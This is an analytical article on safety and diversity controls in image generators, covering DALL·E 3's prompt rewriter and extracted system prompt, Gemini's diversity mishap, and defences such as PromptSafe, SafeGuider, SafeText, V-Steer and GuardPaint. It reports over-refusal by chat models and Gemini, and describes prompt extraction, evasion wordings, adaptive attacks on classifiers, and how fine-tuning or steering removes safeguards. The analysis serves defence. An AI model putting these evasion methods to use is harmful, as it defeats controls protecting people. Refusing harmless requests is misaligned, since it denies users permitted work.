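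Rewriting prompts caused its own problems, which OpenAI calls over-grounding. In one example, rewriting a prompt about tiny potato kings in a palace made of potatoes added two human citizens, a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper also changed the park behind him. A detail meant for one person could also affect another. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him, whose ethnicity it didn't mention, also tended to look Asian, although the word "African" had no such effect.

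The rule could also fail to apply. OpenAI found that a request for two bank employees holding signs with a particular slogan could bypass the diversity step through the context of the chat, but didn't explain why. The request contains nothing forbidden, and a user could write a similar one without trying to evade anything.

### The published instructions

*Now add a walrus* (Willison, 2023) describes how users could read the rewritten prompts by clicking on the pictures in ChatGPT. Willison also inspected the data his browser exchanged with the service and found the message in which ChatGPT sent its prompt to the image model. This is stronger evidence of rewriting than a chatbot's own account of how it works.

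Users extracted the instructions behind the rewriting from ChatGPT. Dustin Miller shared a text it had produced, and Willison got it to reproduce that text. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* notes that the model gave the same text to different accounts, although OpenAI had not confirmed it. Neumann and colleagues regard a model's answers about its own prompt as unreliable, but a long text that stays the same across accounts is probably close to the original. The instructions also match behaviour that OpenAI described in its system card.

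The extracted text instructed ChatGPT to write four prompts by default and make them as varied as possible. Because the model wrote all four together, it could balance the mix across them. The prompts had to state descent and gender "for EACH person using direct terms". The text also instructed the model not to make everyone in an occupation the same gender or race, and allowed the words "various" and "diverse" only for groups of more than three people.

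The prompt did not address historical scenes. It told ChatGPT to diversify all images with people, except for memes, the origins of fictional characters and people who can't be seen in the picture. It also asked ChatGPT, in general terms, to maintain the user's intent. If a user requested the crew of a particular fire station in 1910, ChatGPT would have had to weigh these two instructions against each other.

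A separate safety rule required ChatGPT to replace the names of celebrities and other people with generic descriptions, even when the user asked it to leave the prompt unchanged. The diversity rule contained no such clause. If the text is accurate, OpenAI left the diversity rule easier for users to override.

The early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a recognisable public figure even after the rewriter had replaced the person's name with a phrase such as "a political leader". The image model could still draw famous politicians, and the rest of the description could be enough to produce a likeness of one. OpenAI added refusals, a longer blocklist and a classifier that checked the finished picture.

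With these in place, OpenAI found no public figures in pictures from 500 synthetic prompts requesting them, down from 2.5% of pictures before. It then tried 500 prompts from the early trial that had been especially likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% still did. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts, and the image component blocked another 29.0%, for instance when the classifier rejected the picture. About 36.5% produced pictures without public figures. Because OpenAI reused prompts written for the earlier version, the 0.7% doesn't measure how often someone could get public figures by adapting prompts to the improved system.

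### Asking the rewriter to stop

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, customers couldn't switch the rewriting off, but they could ask for less of it, because the rewriter was a language model that took their words as input. In 2024, Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* gave customers a sentence for this purpose but warned that the system might still alter specific details. The page gave inconsistent instructions on where to put the sentence, after the prompt in one place and before it in another.

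Microsoft presented the sentence partly as a way for customers to compare results with and without rewriting. This was a sensible use, but customers who needed an exact picture still lacked a proper setting. According to the same page, the rewriting added detail and also steered requests away from public figures, copyrighted characters, and sexual, hateful or violent material. Asking for less rewriting could therefore have weakened a safety measure. A content filter then checked the rewritten prompt, so safety didn't depend on the rewriter alone.

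Microsoft had removed the advice from the page by December 2025. A later version described the rewriter's safety guidance more cautiously, as intended to reduce requests for disallowed content. Microsoft referred readers to the content filter for enforcement. These changes don't show that the sentence had stopped working before Microsoft retired the model.

Users had mixed results when they tried to stop DALL·E 3 from rewriting their prompts. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, one user asked for a painting of a sunflower with bees and received a picture based on a much longer prompt. Adding an instruction not to revise the prompt had no effect. A member of the DALL·E 3 team suggested two other wordings, one for very simple prompts and one for prompts that were already long and detailed. Another user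 found that only the first worked for the sunflower prompt, which the team member said was expected for such a short prompt. Other users proposed wordings that worked for them but failed for someone else.

These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post them, and the rewriter could give a different result each time, so a single success or failure is weak evidence. They do illustrate how rewriting could frustrate honest users. One person asked for OpenAI's logo on a green background. The rewritten prompt instead described an emblem of openness and artificial intelligence, and the generator produced a green coin with a dollar sign. This fits OpenAI's policy of describing branded objects in generic terms, but the user got neither the logo nor an explanation.

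The OpenAI employee gave a different reason for rewriting short prompts: DALL·E 3 had learned from very detailed descriptions and worked best with them. A provider could let users turn off the added detail while keeping the safety changes, and one forum user asked for almost exactly this. In the deployed system, the same rewriter did both, and a request for a simpler picture had to compete with all of its instructions.

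### Gemini and the missing exception

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024. About three weeks later, it stopped the feature from drawing people after users showed that it produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

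Raghavan doesn't say whether Google made the change in the prompt, the model's weights or somewhere else. News reports called it "fine-tuning", which usually means further training, but OpenAI used "tuning" for edits to DALL·E 3's system prompt, so the word could mean either. The Gemini case is therefore good evidence about a diversity rule without adequate exceptions, but poor evidence about prompt controls in particular.

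Google intended users to be able to override the default. Raghavan writes that Gemini should have drawn a Black teacher in a classroom or a white veterinarian with a dog when asked. He also writes that Google didn't want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group, which suggests that it sometimes refused prompts that stated an ethnicity. If so, Gemini users couldn't rely on stating an ethnicity, which was the simplest remedy in DALL·E 2.

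After the pause, Google promised extensive testing before it allowed pictures of people again. In a note to staff reported by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai listed further measures, including structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes and more testing by people who try to make the system fail. If the cause was a line in a prompt, Google could have deleted it in minutes, but that would have brought back whatever stereotypes the line was meant to correct. Choosing better exceptions to the line would have taken longer.

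### When "a group of" makes the difference

In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024, shortly after the Gemini pause, and found that its diversity rule often failed to apply where it would have helped. Because they read the rewritten prompts along with the pictures, they could often see which stage had let a stereotype through.

| Request | Diversity in the rewritten prompts | Pictures |
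|---|---|---|
| "a group of rich people" | Their example asks for "a diverse group" | Slightly fewer than half of 20 showed some variety in skin tone |
| "rich people" | None in a typical example | 10 pictures with little ethnic diversity |
| "a successful person" | No ethnicity, gender or age in any of 20 | All 20 showed someone who appeared young, white and male |

The first two requests mean nearly the same thing, yet the words "a group of" seemed to trigger the rule. This fits the extracted instructions, which allowed the word "diverse" only for groups of more than three. "Rich people" also implies several people, but perhaps not clearly enough to trigger the rule.

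The third result doesn't fit the extracted instructions, which required descent and gender for each person. All 20 rewritten prompts omitted both. OpenAI may have changed the instructions since October 2023, the tests may have reached DALL·E 3 through a version with different instructions, or the rewriter may have failed to follow the rule. Without those details, the image model used its own defaults for what a successful person looks like. All 20 pictures showed young white men, so the true share of pictures showing anyone else was probably below 14%.

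Adding "diverse" to the rewritten prompt didn't always change the picture much. Fewer than half of the pictures for "a group of rich people" showed visible variety, and few people of Asian ancestry appeared. The published examples don't show how many of the 20 rewritten prompts contained "diverse", so the cause may be the rewriter, the image model or both. For the single successful person, the rewritten prompts specified a luxurious office and a tailored suit, but the young white man came from the image model.

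Baum and Villasenor also point out that more diversity isn't always right. A street scene in Reykjavik and one in Tokyo should look different, and a rule that gave both the same mix of people would make both unrealistic. OpenAI based its weights for DALL·E 2 on the world's population, but few actual streets have that mix of people. A place name doesn't explicitly state anyone's race, but a sensible rewriter should still take it into account.

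Gemini wrongly applied a diversity rule to images of German soldiers, while DALL·E 3 failed to apply one to images of a successful person, where it was appropriate. Applying the rule more often would help DALL·E 3 but worsen Gemini's error. Both systems needed better judgement about when to apply the rule, which a stronger general instruction wouldn't have supplied.

### Current services

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 12 May 2026 as the date for removing both DALL·E models from the company's API and recommends its GPT Image models as replacements. The findings about DALL·E's hidden words and rewriting instructions therefore describe retired systems.

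The change began in March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation directly into GPT-4o, the model that also conducted the conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes this as a new approach compared with DALL·E 3. When one model handles both the conversation and the image, a separate prompt rewriter is less necessary. However, OpenAI's language models still revise prompts when developers use them to generate images.

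OpenAI let its chat model refuse requests and also blocked unsafe prompts and finished pictures. It tested these safeguards on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around them, sometimes with jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) reports that with the blocks alone, the system produced unsafe output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, unsafe output fell by about a third, to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals more than doubled, to 14.4%.

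These figures resemble the effect of the stern safety prompt in the earlier invented example. If the first score measures harmful requests stopped and the second harmless requests allowed, $d'$ falls from 3.26 to 2.96 and the criterion $c$ falls from −0.07 to −0.42. On that reading, the chat model's refusals made the whole system more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. OpenAI may have calculated the scores on a different mix of requests, so the exact values matter less than the direction. Testers could adapt their prompts in the original conversations but not in the automated rerun, so a persistent user might get more than 2.9% of attempts through.

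OpenAI's newer safeguards also check content before and after generation. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, describes a monitor that examines all text and images sent to the generator and blocks the request if any input violates the company's policy. The monitor also checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes this monitor as a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about both the content rules and what a prompt is meant to achieve. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card for a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

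Microsoft likewise filters both prompts and generated images when customers use OpenAI's newer image models on Azure, and its *Azure OpenAI image generation models* documents a separate error message for each. The example of a successful response contains an image but no revised prompt. Microsoft has said elsewhere that prompt rewriting isn't available for models that return no revised prompt, so Azure probably doesn't apply it to the models in the example. OpenAI's own systems may still alter prompts before generating an image.

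Open models such as Qwen-Image and SANA come with fixed prompts, but these are meant to improve the pictures, not for safety. A service built on one of these models may therefore have a fixed prompt but no safety prompt.

Input and output filters can't replace everything DALL·E 3's rewriter did. They can stop a forbidden picture, but a picture of a successful white man breaks no content rule. The stereotype appears only when twenty pictures all show the same kind of person, so a monitor that checks one picture at a time can't detect it. Providers still need training, rewriting or some other method to vary the people shown.

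Some newer systems also reason before generating an image. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) reports that the model can analyse a task more deeply and produce several pictures from one request when users choose its thinking modes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* gives the maximum as eight pictures and notes that Google's Nano Banana Pro also reasons first. In principle, a model could use this step to vary the people across a set, or to recognise that soldiers in a 1940s German army shouldn't look like a random sample of the world's population, but neither article tests whether it does.

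### Evasion, overreach and lapses

Some failures in these services occur when the user isn't trying to get around the control. Others are evasions, in which the user deliberately obtains a result the provider meant to prevent. OpenAI's testers evaded DALL·E 3's controls by using harmless words for things that look like forbidden ones, and by hinting at public figures without naming them. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) later studied the safety filters of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from outside and found weaknesses that let some harmful requests through.

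Overreach happens when the control changes or blocks a request that should have gone through as written. Examples are the human citizens in the potato kingdom, the race given to a stick figure, the coin in place of a logo, and Gemini's German soldiers. These results occurred without any attack on the system. The users made ordinary or at most unusual requests, and the system applied a rule without enough regard for what they had asked for.

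The twenty successful white men resulted from a lapse, in which the diversity rule failed to apply, rather than from evasion or overreach. Such a lapse is easy to miss because each picture looks reasonable on its own. Overreach is much more visible, since a single absurd picture can spread on social media within hours. Users who evade a safeguard often have a reason to keep quiet about it. Public incidents therefore probably make overreach look more common, relative to evasion and lapses, than it is.

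The distinction also affects what a provider should do next. Stronger wording or more refusals may reduce evasion but can increase overreach, as OpenAI's 2025 figures suggest. Weakening a diversity rule may prevent more images of historically implausible soldiers but make pictures of successful people less diverse. A provider can't tell from a count of complaints which change to make unless the count separates these failures.

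The deployed cases also don't show how much protection the prompt control provided by itself. In OpenAI's test, refusals and blocks stopped 62.8% of 500 difficult requests for public figures. Some of the stopped requests might have produced harmless pictures after rewriting. PromptGuard's 5.84% unsafe ratio measures one control without added refusals or blocks, so it can't be compared with the 0.7% that got through DALL·E 3's combined defences.

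## Defences that adapt to the request or do not depend on the prompt

A fixed control acts as strongly on a request for a museum-style nude as on one for pornography. Some newer defences adjust the correction to the request. Others change the model's weights, modify its internal vectors as it generates, or inspect the picture itself.

### A soft prompt with adjustable strength

*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the learned safety prompt but adds a classifier that sets how strongly the prompt acts. Its four vectors, one for each category of harm that PromptGuard covers, form a true prefix to the user's text.

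The vectors learn from pairs of prompts instead of pairs of pictures. GPT-4o rewrites a malicious prompt into a safe one on the same subject. The researchers keep the pair only if CLIP rates the two texts as similar and Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws a safe picture from the rewrite, which left them with 572 pairs. In training, the frozen image network starts from random noise and makes three predictions: $\epsilon^m$ for the malicious prompt, $\epsilon^s$ for the safe rewrite, and $\tilde\epsilon^m$ for the malicious prompt with the soft prompt in front. The main loss for each pair is

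$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tri}} = \max\big(0,\ \lVert\tilde\epsilon^m - \epsilon^s\rVert^2 - \lVert\tilde\epsilon^m - \epsilon^m\rVert^2 + M\big).$$

The first term of the loss reaches zero once the protected prediction is closer to the safe one than to the malicious one by a margin $M$, whereas PromptGuard's loss has no such stopping point. The second term penalises any change the soft prompt makes to the predictions for the safe rewrites.

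The classifier, or gate, gives each request a toxicity score $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies the learned vectors by $\gamma$. Malicious prompts scored 0.99 on average, so they got nearly the full correction.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, PromptSafe had an average unsafe ratio of 2.36%, compared with 6.22% for PromptGuard in the same test. The two tied on sexual prompts, and PromptSafe's largest advantage was on political prompts (4.48% compared with 10.95%). PromptSafe added no measurable time to the 0.58 seconds needed to generate each image.

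With PromptSafe, the CLIP score on harmless captions fell only from 26.56 to 26.30, but it fell to 22.55 when the soft prompt was used without the gate. The gate misclassified 7% of harmless prompts, and the average toxicity score across all harmless prompts was 0.07, which suggests that it scores most of them near zero and a few near one. If 93% of harmless requests kept the unprotected score and 7% fell to 22.55, the average would be 26.28, almost exactly the reported figure. PromptSafe therefore probably leaves most users' pictures alone and badly damages a few. The loss was larger, at 0.65 points, on a caption collection that the gate had not been trained on.

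Jing and colleagues describe two of their tests as adaptive attacks, but neither uses text that a person could type. One interferes with the training of the soft prompt and raises the unsafe ratio from 6.25% to 9.13%. The other shifts the prompt's vector directly to mislead the gate, which raises the ratio to 11.00% and lowers the gate's accuracy on malicious prompts from 99.13% to 69.63%. An attack by a user could produce a ratio below 11%, because the user may be unable to find words that produce those vectors. The ratio could also be higher, because the test limited the size of the shift and aimed only at the gate, while a user could search for words that fool the gate and still produce the forbidden picture. Two published jailbreak methods succeeded 1.25% and 0.42% of the time, down from 13.75% and 8.40%. Jing and colleagues don't report rerunning these methods against PromptSafe, so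 they are best read as transferred attacks.

The gate mainly helps keep the request from outweighing the correction. Because most harmless requests avoid the correction, the provider can make it stronger, much as FairPro can tailor its system prompt to the request. A long description may still outweigh the four vectors, though, and anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

### Deleting the words that make a prompt unsafe

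SafeGuider, by Qi and colleagues, removes tokens from prompts that look unsafe and adds none. A small classifier rates each prompt using the vector of CLIP's end marker, which summarises the whole text. If the prompt looks safe, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, the system tests how much safer dropping each token makes the prompt, then searches for a subset of the tokens that the classifier rates as clearly safe and whose vector still resembles the original. For example, it might drop "bloodied" from "A bloodied firefighter beside a burning house".

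The method puts no provider text in the input, so the user has nothing to dilute or outweigh. It instead removes the words that would have outweighed a prefix. A longer prompt doesn't help the user either, because the classifier and the image model receive the same truncated text.

Across nine sets of harmful prompts, SafeGuider's classifier missed at most 5.48% of any set. It wrongly flagged 0.15% of one set of harmless captions and 0.70% of another. But catching a prompt did not always make the picture safe. On the sexual attack prompts, a detector found 82% to 93% fewer exposed body parts in pictures made with SafeGuider than in unprotected ones.

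Qi and colleagues also ran a real adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew the defence and optimised the prompt against it. The attack minimised

$$(1-\delta)\,L_{\text{image}} + \delta\,L_{\text{evade}},$$

where the first term rewards a harmful picture and the second rewards getting past the classifier. When the attack aimed only at the classifier ($\delta = 1$), 7.34% of the prompts evaded it, but only 13.33% of those gave an unsafe picture, for a combined success rate of 0.98%. The best compromise, at $\delta = 0.5$, reached 1.84%. The two aims conflict because the classifier and the image model read the same text vectors, so wording that looks harmless to one tends to produce a harmless picture from the other.

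The 1.84% is still too favourable because it treats every prompt the classifier caught as a failed attack. On the same collection of prompts, about 17% of the exposed body parts survived the deletion step. The developers also ran the attack themselves, using one algorithm, and the work of Nasr and colleagues on language models shows that an outside team can find much more.

The search for safe wording is slow. With it, SafeGuider's total overhead was about 12 seconds per prompt on the developers' hardware, where an image took 65 seconds. In the faster set-up that Jing and colleagues used, SafeGuider raised the average time per image from 0.58 to 6.25 seconds. Prompts that pass the classifier skip the search, so most honest users would wait no longer than before. On an open model, the operator can skip SafeGuider as easily as they can leave out a prefix.

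### Retraining the text encoder

A provider can avoid that kind of removal by building the policy into the model's weights. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, retrained only the text encoder and left the image network alone. If $\tau$ is the original encoder and $\tau_s$ the new one, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\,\lVert \tau_s(x) - \tau(x)\rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\,\lvert\cos(\tau_s(x), \tau(x))\rvert.$$

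The first term keeps the vectors of safe prompts where they were. The second rotates the vectors of unsafe prompts until they are at right angles to their original directions. When the unmodified encoder's output vectors were changed by the same amount, rotating them removed 99.3% of the nudity, while lengthening them removed 35.7%.

Training used 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts and targeted only sexual content. The loss moves an unsafe prompt away from its old meaning but doesn't specify a new one. PromptGuard and PromptSafe learn from a safe version of the same scene, so they are more likely to give a careless user something close to the picture they wanted.

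SafeText removed 98.7% to 99.4% of the nudity on four sets of hand-written prompts, and 98.4%, 99.2% and 100% under three jailbreak methods. The 98.4% is the most informative figure because it comes from SneakyPrompt, an adaptive attack that queried the retrained model and revised its prompts in response. The other two methods prepared their prompts with a separate encoder and then transferred them. But SneakyPrompt uses only the model's outputs, while an attacker with the weights could compute gradients through the new encoder. Hu and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work.

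Retraining adds no time per picture, but it changes harmless pictures somewhat. Pictures made before and after retraining, from the same prompt and starting noise, had a perceptual distance (LPIPS) of about 0.21, compared with at least 0.50 for six other methods. On five other image models, SafeText removed between 90.2% and 99.8% of nudity.

The 98% for SafeText and the 82% for SafeGuider come from different papers and, as with UCE, aren't directly comparable. Both teams also tested a third defence, SafeGen, on prompts from the same jailbreak method, Ring-A-Bell, and counted body parts with the same detector. But SafeGen removed 95.1% of the nudity in Hu and colleagues' test and 76.8% in Qi and colleagues' test.

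### Why fine-tuning can undo what omission cannot

Removing a prefix doesn't disable SafeText because its policy is in the changed encoder rather than the prompt. All text the user submits passes through that encoder, and there are no extra tokens to omit, cut off or dilute.

Someone who holds the weights can undo SafeText's changes, though, by training the text encoder on suitable examples to move the vectors of unsafe prompts back to their old positions. The image network can still draw the forbidden material, because SafeText does not change it. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attacker may not need to train anything, because the model uses a public CLIP encoder and putting the original file back would restore the old behaviour. Hu and colleagues test neither attack, but both follow from the design.

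Spreading the change over more of the model would prevent users from removing it by swapping out one component, but not by further fine-tuning. Users of a hosted service cannot swap components, and they can fine-tune the model only if the provider offers that option. A defence built into the weights is therefore hard to remove while the provider keeps the weights, but easier to remove once it releases them.

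### Training and steering the instruction hierarchy

Developers can train the ranking of instructions into a language model's weights, as Mu and colleagues did. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews several variants of this training. Some use programs instead of human or model judgements to check whether an answer obeys the rule. Another adds a learned vector to every token to mark whether it came from the system, the user or outside data, which could help with the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found.

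The effect of such training only partly survives removal of the prompt. The tendency to rank instructions stays in the weights, but the instructions themselves are in the prompt. If the operator deletes "do not write about violence", a model that always puts the system prompt first has no rule about violence to follow. SafeText, by contrast, stores the policy itself in the weights. Further fine-tuning can also reverse the trained ranking, for example by rewarding answers that follow the user over the system prompt.

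Zeng and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no training. When a language model reads a prompt, each attention head stores a value vector $v_t$ for every token and later mixes these vectors according to the attention weights $\alpha_t$. Their method, V-Steer, multiplies the stored values:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t v_t \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_t \alpha_t m_t v_t,$$

with $m_t = 3.5$ for tokens of the system instruction, $0.25$ for tokens of the conflicting lower-ranked instruction, and $1$ for everything else. The system's words gain a factor of 14 relative to the user's. In the earlier dilution example, five prefix tokens competed with 70 user tokens that had equal scores, so they had one fourteenth of the user text's weight. V-Steer would make the two equal in any head that it changes.

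For each head, the program calculates how much each of the two instructions contributes to the score of the first word the model is about to write. It edits only the heads in which the lower-ranked instruction contributes more. Editing every head worked slightly better but produced degenerate, repetitive text in 0.29% of answers instead of 0.02%.

On a benchmark of simple conflicts, such as a system prompt that asks for English and a user who asks for French, three models followed the system prompt 4% to 18% of the time. With V-Steer, they followed it 70% to 92% of the time. Adding a sentence that the model must always follow the system's constraint brought the rate to 32% at best. The added sentence also barely changed which attention heads favoured the user's instruction, which may explain why stronger wording often helps little.

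Results on a broader benchmark, IHEval, are more mixed. The table gives percentage scores for following formatting rules, keeping to a task, and resisting attempts to hijack the model or extract its secrets. The first two trained versions use the method of Mu and colleagues.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: rules | Task | Safety | Llama 3.1 8B: rules | Task | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 38.1 | 11.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
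| Hierarchy stated in the prompt | 16.6 | 21.8 | 14.6 | 17.0 | 10.9 | 26.8 |
| Trained on good answers | 24.9 | 33.7 | 61.2 | 25.2 | 31.4 | 77.1 |
| Good answers and preference pairs | 53.3 | 46.2 | 20.7 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 85.5 |
| Trained with checking programs | 53.5 | 47.6 | 37.6 | 54.9 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| V-Steer | 54.8 | 45.5 | 30.4 | 70.8 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| V-Steer and stated hierarchy | 48.2 | 27.4 | 46.3 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 54.2 |

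V-Steer does best on rules, while training does best on safety. Training results depend heavily on the model. Adding preference pairs raised Llama's safety score from 77.1 to 85.5 but cut Qwen's from 61.2 to 20.7. These scores come from fixed test cases, so they provide little evidence about how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapts. Retrained models resisted optimised injections better on average than DefensiveTokens did. However, Nasr and colleagues broke one of those retraining methods, StruQ, in every case they tried.

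V-Steer hardly slows the model (10.4 milliseconds per token against 10.3), but it needs the conflicting words to be identified. In the simple tests, the program could find them by matching known patterns. A deployed system would need another model to mark them, or it could strengthen the whole system message and weaken the whole user message. This cruder version lowered Llama's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 66.1% to 57.6%. A gentler setting kept the score at 64.2% but reduced compliance on the simple conflicts from about 83% to 61%. Even the targeted version lowered Llama's two safety scores by eight or nine points when the two instructions agreed.

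Steering addresses order and outweighing but not removal, because it needs a system instruction to strengthen. It can also be used to weaken instructions. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues weakened instructions attributed to a person of high authority and strengthened those from a person of lower rank, and the model's preference for authority fell sharply. Someone who runs an open model could weaken the provider's instruction in the same way. The main experiments did not test steering against text written to defeat it.

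### Checking the picture

Defences that check the generated picture don't depend on how the user phrased the request or what happened to the prefix. The simplest is an output classifier such as Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker, which replaces pictures it classifies as unsafe with black ones. Qi and colleagues tested it on six sets of sexual attack prompts and found that between 7% and 65% of the prompts got past it, depending on the set. The checker also wrongly blocked 0.6% and 2.3% of the pictures from two sets of harmless captions. The attack prompts came from existing methods and collections, so a weak classifier can fail badly even against attacks that weren't designed for it.

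Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, check the picture while it forms and try to repair it. Clear shapes usually appear after 70% to 80% of the denoising steps, so the recommended setting inspects only the last two. A second network, the auditor, looks for nudity or violence in the unfinished picture and marks the region. A separately trained model then paints five alternatives for that region, and the auditor scores each one:

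$$u_i = \max(0,\ S_i - S_0 - 0.01)\cdot \mathbf{1}[P_i \ge \tau_P]\cdot \mathbf{1}[F_i \ge \tau_F]\cdot B_i.$$

$S_i$ is the safety of the repaired picture, and $S_0$ is the safety of the original. $P_i$ measures visual quality and $F_i$ measures the match with the prompt, and both must reach a threshold. $B_i$ is the auditor's confidence that the repair suppressed the harmful content. The system inserts the alternative with the highest $u_i$ and continues denoising.

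If every $u_i$ is zero, the system keeps the original picture, even though the auditor has just flagged it. This rule protects image quality, but a safety control would normally block the picture. The case was not rare, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium accepted a repair in only 62.5% of the rounds at the recommended setting in a small timing test with ten adversarial prompts. The threshold for $F_i$ also lets the user's words influence the repair to some extent. A safe picture matches an explicit request poorly, so the more clearly the user asks for forbidden material, the more likely a good repair is to fail this test. Dhoot and colleagues therefore relax the threshold near the end of denoising, which should reduce the problem but not remove it.

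GuardPaint's results vary by model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced the success rate of one attack method from 8.25% to 1.94% and that of another from 7.00% to 1.79%. On the newer FLUX.1, the second attack's success rate fell only from 8.25% to 6.99%. The paper describes one result on SDXL as a reduction to near zero, but the rate fell only from 5.25% to 3.92%. The rates without GuardPaint come from an existing benchmark instead of a new run, so differences in set-up may explain some of the smaller reductions.

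None of the attacks targeted the auditor, and Dhoot and colleagues call attacks that do so an open threat. The auditor missed 22% of nude pictures and 11% of violent ones on its ordinary test set, and an attacker could exploit these errors. Repairs are also slow. Handling an adversarial prompt took from 28 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 145 seconds on FLUX.1, while a harmless picture adds only the time the auditor needs for its inspections.

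GuardPaint addresses all three failures of a prefix, as long as the person running the model leaves it switched on. It doesn't solve the problem of museum-style nudes. The rules for labelling the auditor's training pictures count classical nudes as safe, but the paper's examples of adversarial prompts include a request for an oil painting of a nude Greek statue. GuardPaint also doesn't replace a diversity prefix, because stereotypes don't trigger the auditor.

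### A fixed prefix as one layer among several

A provider can combine these defences with a fixed prefix, which costs little and, if written in plain words, is quick to change. An honest user who carelessly writes a prompt that would produce gore gets a usable picture with a working prefix, but only a black square with an output classifier.

Some evidence suggests that combining defences gives more protection than using one alone. On one of the Stable Diffusion 2 models, retraining on filtered data had reduced the share of unsafe pictures from sexual prompts from 72.5% to 29.0%, and PromptSafe reduced it further. Combining defences was less reliable in the language-model tests. Across all of IHEval, adding a statement of the hierarchy to V-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 38.3% to 47.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 37.0% to 33.0%.

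The main objection to relying on layers is that two of them add little protection if they fail on the same inputs. Suppose a prefix fails on 10% of harmful requests and an output check also fails on 10%. The chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{prefix fails}) \times P(\text{check fails} \mid \text{prefix fails}).$$

If the failures are independent, the last term is 10% and only 1% of harmful requests get through. But some requests may be hard for both layers, perhaps because they ask for an unusual style that neither was trained on. The table assumes that one harmful request in ten is hard for both. In every row, each layer on its own fails on 10% of all harmful requests.

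| Failures | Each layer fails on hard requests | Each layer fails on other requests | Both fail, all requests | Both fail, hard requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Partly shared | 55% | 5% | 3.3% | 30% |
| Mostly shared | 91% | 1% | 8.3% | 83% |

For every 1,000 harmful requests, the output check alone lets 100 through. Adding the prefix stops 90 of these in the first row but only 17 in the last. A provider that knew only the two separate failure rates couldn't tell which row applied.

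The last column matters most for a deliberate attacker, who will look for the hard requests and send only those. With mostly shared failures, that attacker succeeds 83% of the time, ten times the average. Even with independent layers, 20 attempts at 1% each give an 18% chance of at least one success. The average is a fairer guide for honest users, who aren't searching for weak points.

Layers are more likely to fail together if they read the same information. PromptSafe's gate and SafeGuider's classifier both rely on CLIP's summary of the prompt, so wording that gets past one may well get past the other. A text classifier and a picture classifier read different information, so if an innocent phrase happens to produce a violent picture, the picture classifier can still catch what the text classifier missed. Layers can also interfere with each other, as when PromptSan-Suffix seemed to cause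 errors in the text classifier that its companion method relied on.

The provider can measure how much the prefix helps by running the complete system with and without it on the same harmful requests, then repeating the comparison with attacks optimised against each version. A prefix that stops only 17 more harmful pictures in 1,000 may not be worth keeping if it makes other users' pictures worse.
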